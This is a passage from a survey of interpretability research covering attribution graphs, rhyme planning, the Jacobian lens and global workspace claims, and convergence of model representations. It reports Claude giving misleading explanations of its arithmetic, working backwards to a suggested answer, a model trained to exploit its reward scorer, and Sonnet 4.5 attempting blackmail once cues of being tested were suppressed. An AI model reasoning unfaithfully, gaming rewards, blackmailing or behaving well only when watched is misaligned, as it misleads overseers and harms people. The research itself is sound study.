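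The overlap across the three languages was only partial. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. English also had a privileged role, because the features for largeness often raised the score of the English word more directly than that of its French or Chinese equivalent.

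To test whether the sharing extends beyond this example, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. It describes the shared features as a kind of universal "language of thought". A language also needs rules for combining concepts, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that representations of many concepts are shared.

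### What Claude said about its arithmetic

On the prompt "36+59=", the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. This fits earlier findings that open models use narrow heuristics and clock-like representations.

The model has a separate step for combining 6 and 9 because a feature only adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two sums use the same four inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, and neither equals 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features that respond to particular pairs, much like entries in the addition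 table that children memorise.

When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation showed the same parallel calculations as before. Claude did look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but it roughly estimated the whole sum instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens, so its explanation would mislead anyone using it to predict Claude's mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's abilities to do arithmetic and to explain it come from different parts of training. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in human writing, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

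Written reasoning can be wrong in the same way. The researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, and suggested an answer. Claude wrote out a calculation that reached that answer. According to the graph, Claude had worked backwards from the suggestion, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the result changed to match, which confirms this independently of the graph. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

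### What the graphs miss

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the missing part ends up in the error terms, which influence features in the graph but are themselves unexplained. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. When Haiku was asked for malicious code in a prompt written in scrambled capital letters, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't find out why it refused.

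Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended there. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B without showing how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless". Neuronpedia has since added a tool that also traces how attention patterns arise.

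The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature being off can affect the answer. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer questions by default, and familiar names suppress them. When it makes up facts about someone whose name it merely recognises, it does so because those features are off.

A graph can also be complete and still wrong about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Longer chains of influence are therefore less trustworthy.

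Reading a graph also takes time. A trained reader can see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, before any testing. Anthropic estimates a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, while the written reasoning of current models can run to thousands. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically to reduce this work.

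### Rhymes chosen in advance

The researchers were most surprised to find that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts writing a line. They had expected it to pick a rhyming word only when it reached the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline character before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like". In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a new word's features made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

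Outsiders couldn't repeat this directly, since both Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the tools for open models. That August, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reported joint work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode to extend them. Training the transcoders has also become practical for small models. With *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, training one for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

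Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that to count as planning, a model must represent a future word, and that representation must both cause the model to produce the word and shape the words leading up to it. Reading the future word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the next numbers from the activations of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

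They first tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on simple cases. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it should, and the smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct choices of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures. On 985 rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time. Models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. Ameisen also worked on the original study, so this test on new models isn't fully independent.

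In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested seven combinations of model and transcoder, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In each combination, an intervention worked at only one position, as in Haiku, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Intervening at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. The intervention changed the probabilities enough to alter the text in only two combinations. When Jacopin intervened at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

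These transcoders are much smaller than Anthropic's, and Jacopin selected features by the words they promote instead of tracing them back from an answer, so he could have missed the planning features. To rule this out, he replaced the entire activation at the newline in every layer with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which is good evidence that these small models don't store a plan at the newline. He describes his results as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right because Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger.

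Size may not be the whole explanation. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined features for words that rhyme with "night" in two models of similar size. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature was active at the newline before a line that had to rhyme, but not after the couplet was finished, and steering at that newline could change the rhyme. Neither was true of Llama 3.1 8B.

### From single cases to general claims

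Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". One good case is enough to show that language models sometimes choose a word before they need it, but not how often. The published cases are also a biased sample, because they come from prompts on which the method worked.

Transcoders could in principle show how features interact across prompts, because part of the weight between two features doesn't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these general weights, but millions of features share the same residual stream, so large weights connect many features that are never active together. Emphasizing pairs that are active together made the connections easier to interpret but missed features that suppress one another. The general weights were readable for two-digit addition, where features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed one that promotes numbers ending in 5. They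 remained hard to understand for most other behaviour.

Two graphs can also look different even if the model does much the same thing in both cases, because the features can be too specialised to show what the cases have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specialised features.

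Testing one hypothesis on many prompts and several models seems more promising. The study of "a" and "an" did this, using graphs to find features to alter across a whole dataset. Earlier studies give the Dallas result similar support, since they also found two-step recall in language models, though not in every case. Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, may make such tests easier. But Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on their measures, so which unit to use is an open question here too.

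In safety checks, finding nothing is much harder to interpret than finding something. Lindsey and colleagues traced a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and found features for those flaws active in every conversation with a user. But they knew about the hidden goal beforehand. They say that finding nothing alarming in an unfamiliar model should only slightly reduce suspicion, because their method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

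## Reading intermediate states in words, and the global workspace claim

An attribution graph takes hours to read and covers a single answer. Several quicker methods translate a single activation from the middle of a model into words. Researchers who developed the most ambitious of these methods also think that language models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report and reason with, much as people can report only a small part of what their brains are doing.

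### The logit lens and models that describe activations

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the step that normally turns the final residual stream into token scores to read an earlier layer. If a model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and the lens ranks "spider" highly halfway through the network, the model has probably identified the animal on its way to the answer, "8". The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a state near the end already resembles the final one. States in earlier layers resemble it less, so the lens often returns words that make no sense there.

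The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. But in a question about legs, an activation that represents "spider" usually leads to the output "8", so the map can learn to return "8" at a layer where the model has only worked out "spider".

Other methods produce whole sentences. Researchers can copy an activation into a prompt that asks the same model to explain it, or train a second model to answer questions about activations. They can also train a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Sentences can express things that a list of words can't, such as who is deceiving whom.

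But a describer is itself a language model, so it is good at guessing details that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation records only that a text is about a doctor and a patient, the describer may add that the patient is waiting for test results, because stories about doctors often include this. Comparing the description with the original text won't reliably catch such guesses, since many of them will be right. Rebuilding the activation from the description is a better check, but it can miss an invented detail if the rest of the description is enough for a good reconstruction.

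### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that returns only single tokens but leaves less room for guessing. It measures how a small change to an intermediate state would change the model's output, now or later in the text, averaged over many texts.

Let h(t) be the residual stream at some layer and position t. A small change to it alters the final-layer state at that position and at every later position t′. A table called a Jacobian records how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of h. The lens uses the average of these tables:

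J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts similar to those used in training. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W contains the stored vector for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, one fixed table replaces all the remaining layers. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

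A model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows how the Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens. Suppose the first number at the final layer is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "web". Between a middle layer and the final layer, a small increase in the first number raises the final second number by twice as much, and the second number becomes the final first number. For the middle-layer activation (3, 0.5), J · h is (0.5, 6), so the Jacobian lens ranks "web" first. The logit lens decodes (3, 0.5) directly, as if the numbers meant the same thing at every layer, so it ranks "spider" first.

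Averaging over texts also matters, because it recovers the word for a concept instead of one particular use of it. In a question about legs, pushing the activation towards "spider" mainly makes the model more likely to say "8". Averaged over a thousand texts, the same push mainly makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

The method gives every token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 vectors are typically active above chance. They never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions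 would explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

### Report and control

The researchers chose these directions only for their effect on what the model says. They then tested for five properties that psychologists associate with conscious thoughts in people. We can report these thoughts, control them, reason with them and use them for many purposes, and most of what the brain does never becomes conscious.

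To test report, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens. They then measured how strongly the activation extended along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The model answered "Rugby". This result is partly true by construction, since the lens selects directions that affect output. A better test is whether swapping the rest of each concept's representation would work just as well.

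To answer this question, they recorded the model's activation when prompted with "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which held only 6 to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Before using these parts for swaps, they scaled both to the same strength. They later ran a similar test with questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about spiders.

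| Swap | Named item: target among the top five outputs | Unspoken step: target is the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect passed through the J-space, because later layers could use the remainder to recompute the concept and write it there.

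To test whether the model could control its intermediate states, the researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the lens, although the sentence didn't mention fruit. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A target concept hardly ever appeared without an instruction. It appeared often when the model was told to think about it, and sometimes even when the model was told to ignore it. Merely mentioning a concept could work almost as well as asking the model to focus on it, so some of what looks like deliberate control may be priming.

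### Unspoken steps and shared concepts

When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's intermediate state changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This result uses a different method to support the earlier evidence of two-step recall from attribution graphs.

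Swapping an intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's layers. This suggests that the model works in two steps, because if the "spider" vector simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

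The fourth property is that one representation can serve many purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was weak in the lens. The model may store small numbers in some other form, or handle them outside any workspace, and the trials don't show which.

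### What works without the J-space

To test the last property, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

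They also returned to the character count that helps Claude decide when to break a line. During ordinary line breaking, the count did not appear in the lens, and replacing the forties with the sixties didn't move the break. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46, but the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model had the count in both cases but apparently moved it into the J-space only when it needed to report it or do something unusual with it.

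They then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice exams and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, and the model still wrote fluently. Performance on translation, summaries and sonnets fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then keep the intermediate results in the text.

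The researchers describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. That fits the Spanish example well, but it is less clear why translating a sentence should need the J-space when answering exam questions doesn't. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They also acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need it.

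### Asking a model to notice an injected thought

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, ran the best-known tests of whether models can notice their own internal states. He added a concept's vector to a model's activations, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. The model can't answer by rereading the prompt, because the concept isn't there. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and injection strength.

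Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of this test. They first injected nothing and began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already ranked highly while the model was reading the question. They then injected a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", during the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials and didn't mention it elsewhere in its answer.

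The "elephant" answer was false, since nobody had injected a thought, but the model seems to have reported whatever was in its J-space when it read the question. Naming a concept that is present is therefore weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because the model might name its strongest active concept whether or not it can tell that a concept was injected. Results from a test that begins the model's answer for it with a claim of detection also aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because his models had to notice the injection first.

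The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. Switching these heads off reduced how often the model named the injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. These results link the model's reports to a specific mechanism, which earlier behavioural tests of introspection didn't do.

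### What global workspace theory predicts

The paper's name refers to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, such as those for vision and movement, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long connections across the brain. Their version also predicts ignition, a sudden and sustained response in many brain areas about a quarter of a second after an image appears. A faint image produces only a brief, local response, but a slightly stronger one triggers ignition.

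Gurnee and colleagues looked for analogues of these features in Claude's structure. To test for limited capacity, they gave the model lists of unrelated words and found only about six in the lens at any time, counted across all the middle layers. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. So 25 active vectors can represent a single idea. To test for broadcast, they measured how strongly the next feed-forward layer responds to different directions, and found that it responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions.

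To test for ignition, they blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country and then switched abruptly to the other. They measured this without the lens, so the lens can't have caused the switch. But a network that sorts inputs into categories might also switch abruptly without a workspace, and Janiak and colleagues had already found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models.

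### What the theory's founders accept and what they miss

Anthropic invited several experts to comment, and Dehaene and Naccache were the most enthusiastic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They had argued that a conscious machine needs two capacities: making information globally available for flexible use, and monitoring itself. They accept that the J-space provides the first and see preliminary signs of the second. They are particularly struck that nobody designed the J-space, and suggest that brains and networks may both develop a workspace because it is a good way to chain reasoning steps and reuse results.

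They list many differences between the model and the brain. They don't think the results fully demonstrate ignition, even after the experiment with blended countries, and suggest testing for it by showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops between areas, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass, though they think its many layers and its use of its own output as input may partly make up for this. Because Claude has no body that could feel pleasure or pain and no lasting memory of its conversations, they doubt that it has a continuous sense of self. They don't think the absence of dedicated workspace neurons matters to whether machines can be conscious.

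Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that psychologists use on people, including one that asks a person to avoid the obvious answer, which seems to require conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage hinting at France and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early middle layers barely affected the first task, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Another proposal led to a test with sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space harms prediction of the last word only when other words come in between. Dehaene and Naccache therefore contributed to the evidence as well as reviewing it. Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their commentary.

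### A set of representations or a workspace

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which separates three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that receive its broadcasts.

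They find the evidence strong for the weakest claim and suggestive for a stream. Their main worry is that the lens picks out directions because they affect later output, so it isn't surprising if these directions also have unusually large effects inside the network. Representations useful for arithmetic and others useful for fiction could both pass this filter without having anything else in common. An account of how information gets into the J-space would help settle this, but Gurnee and colleagues don't have one, nor do they claim to have found separate modules.

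Another problem is that the lens has only one direction per token. "Dog" and "DOG" have separate vectors, while "sheepdog" may have none. If Claude has a workspace, the J-space is at best a rough approximation of it. Gurnee and colleagues accept this, and add that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. The rough approximation makes it harder to count what a workspace holds. It probably also makes the swaps less effective, so the true effects could be larger than measured.

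### Replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, whose commentary appears in the same collection, tried to reproduce the results with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He says they replicated the core claims, though the detailed results were mixed. Swaps affected the model's reports only weakly, and instructions to think about a concept worked moderately well. Tests on several languages and on misspelled words succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to the weaker model.

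In the two-step questions, which are the most important case, swapping the unspoken concept did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda points out that the vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. Changing "France" would then change the answer directly, without a second step of reasoning. The depth comparison in Claude counts against this explanation, but the Qwen data do not. I think the replication supports the lens as a way to read concepts from an activation better than it supports the claim that models reason in the J-space.

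Nanda also questions experiments in which the model writes long answers. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario designed to tempt it. After the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. But removing these vectors may just stop the model from writing the words, and what a model has written affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the model hadn't attempted blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

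He was more impressed by the lens as a source of hypotheses, and expects it to miss things and raise false alarms. It also takes little compute, since ten texts work almost as well as the 1,000 Anthropic averaged over. Nanda's team used 25.

### Access and experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two things that people call consciousness. Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, action and speech. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for someone in pain. The J-space experiments concern only access consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says they don't show whether Claude feels anything.

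Whether the results are indirect evidence of experience depends on how access and experience are related. Dehaene and Naccache think that a detailed enough explanation of access will leave no further mystery, so on their view evidence for a workspace is evidence for consciousness, though perhaps of a limited and unfamiliar kind. Others think experience requires living cells, a body or something else that Claude lacks. Butlin and colleagues also point out that global workspace theory was developed to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it may leave out conditions that every human brain meets and a language model doesn't. They consider the results the strongest evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on the models' internals, but remain highly uncertain and raise their estimate only modestly.

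When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but in a flatter, more mechanical style. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe how someone feels on opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to supply the material for writing about anyone's feelings, so Claude's descriptions of its own feelings are a poor guide to whether it has any.

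## What the findings say about human language, the brain and intelligence in general

Most results so far concern a single network or a small family of networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some rhymes in advance, and GPT-2 small represents the days of the week as points on a circle, but another network might do neither. Such findings would be stronger evidence about intelligence in general if they also held across networks with little in common, or in people.

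### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will recover that world's structure.

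Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, because they have different lengths and the individual numbers mean different things. Researchers instead compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and listed the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. Suppose that, with lists of only three, the nearest images to a photograph of a husky show a wolf, a sled and a snowfield, and the nearest captions describe a wolf, a sled and a poodle. Two of the three match, so the husky scores 0.67. The overall score is the average over all items:

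score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

where k is the length of the lists. Identical neighbour lists give 1, and unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on the Wikipedia test.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. More surprisingly, the better a language model trained only on text was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists matched those of the vision models. But the best match was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether that means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

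They suggest several reasons for convergence. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training seems to favour simple ones. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell which observations occur close together. For these, the dot product of the activations for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

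log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If 10% of scenes contain something red and 2% contain an apple, chance alone would put both in 0.2% of scenes. If they actually share 1%, the value is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Two pictures then occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions learn the same values.

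Colours fit this argument quite well. Huh and colleagues roughly recovered the layout of human colour perception, both from how often colours occur near one another in images and from language models. But pictures and sentences don't usually carry exactly the same information. A picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence can't convey everything about an eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can't converge on information that only one of them receives.

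### Scores that rise without any similarity

A common alternative to neighbour lists is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same items, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars measure the total size of a table's entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

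*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this score can rise even when two models share nothing. With 1,000 items and 4,000 numbers per activation, even two sets of random numbers will have many directions that line up by accident. Larger models have longer activations, so they look more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

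Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each one belongs to the wrong image, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. A real score counts only if it beats nearly all the shuffled ones. If the threshold from the shuffled scores is 0.40 and the real score is 0.55, the corrected score is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. When the score is the best match over many layers, they search all the layers again after each shuffle, so that the threshold also accounts for high scores found by chance in a search that large.

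Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour lists stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

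*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of this kind change two things at once. Neighbour lists cover small groups of items and ignore exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on distances, so a difference between the two scores could come from either change. Gröger and colleagues have a partial answer, because a version of CKA restricted to nearby items also showed no alignment after correction. That suggests the networks don't share exact distances.

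### Neighbours in a larger crowd

Comparing two models' lists of nearest neighbours can overstate their agreement when there are few items. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models can pick it for lack of alternatives. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more items. With lists of ten neighbours, one vision model and one language model saw their agreement score fall from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With many cars available, the vision model's nearest image might show a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption might name the same make.

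Finding the same neighbours in a larger collection is harder for any pair of models, so the fall alone would prove little. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the neighbour lists in proportion to the collection, to 1% of all items, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories, and the original test also measured agreement at this level, because its ten neighbours were about 1% of the items.

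Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, which might explain the missing detail. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a model write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes such as breeds of dog. Richer captions improved the agreement between vision and language models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the two kinds of model agreed on the full ordering of distances between images only 51 to 58% as well as two vision models did. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models arrange fine detail differently. But within a single class, where the distinctions are about as fine as any in the test, agreement reached 77 to 85% of the level for two vision models, which fits that conclusion poorly.

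They also checked whether the trend continued, using 55 language models, many released after the original paper. Alignment had levelled off. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the newer models' average.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. With detailed captions written by people, 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated clearly with their alignment with a recent vision model (r = 0.66, against 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions). The correlation survived when the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality matters more than its length. The correlation was also strong for school science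 questions (0.73) but not significant for mathematics problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like.

This defends the trend well, but it doesn't answer the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. They found scores a little above 0.3 when comparing vision models with language models, and about 0.5 when comparing two models of the same kind. A score of 0.3 is still remarkable for networks trained separately, and it is higher than the scores of CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with captions.

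### Shared data or a shared world

Networks could also resemble each other because they learned from the same material. Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web, and from Wikipedia. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of small networks on datasets that overlapped by a controlled amount. The more training examples two networks shared, the more similar their representations tended to be.

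Two networks might become alike because they trained on the same data, or because they learned the same task from separate examples. The second is closer to what the platonic hypothesis predicts. To separate these causes, researchers made 800,000 images that each combine a digit, a shape and a colour. Both networks in a pair saw identical images, but one might learn to name the shape while the other learned to name the digit. Networks were more alike when their tasks overlapped more, and most alike when they shared both data and tasks. These were small image classifiers and language models, so we can't tell from the results how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from shared text.

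The same experiment is hard to run on large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable at this scale, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open question. It cites comparisons between vision and language models as the best evidence against shared data as the explanation, because images and text overlap very little as data. This evidence helps, but people chose which photographs to take and post, just as they chose what to write. Two networks trained on human records might therefore converge on the part of reality that people pay attention to.

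Similar representations also don't imply similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that language models process a question in similar ways but diverge as they work towards an answer.

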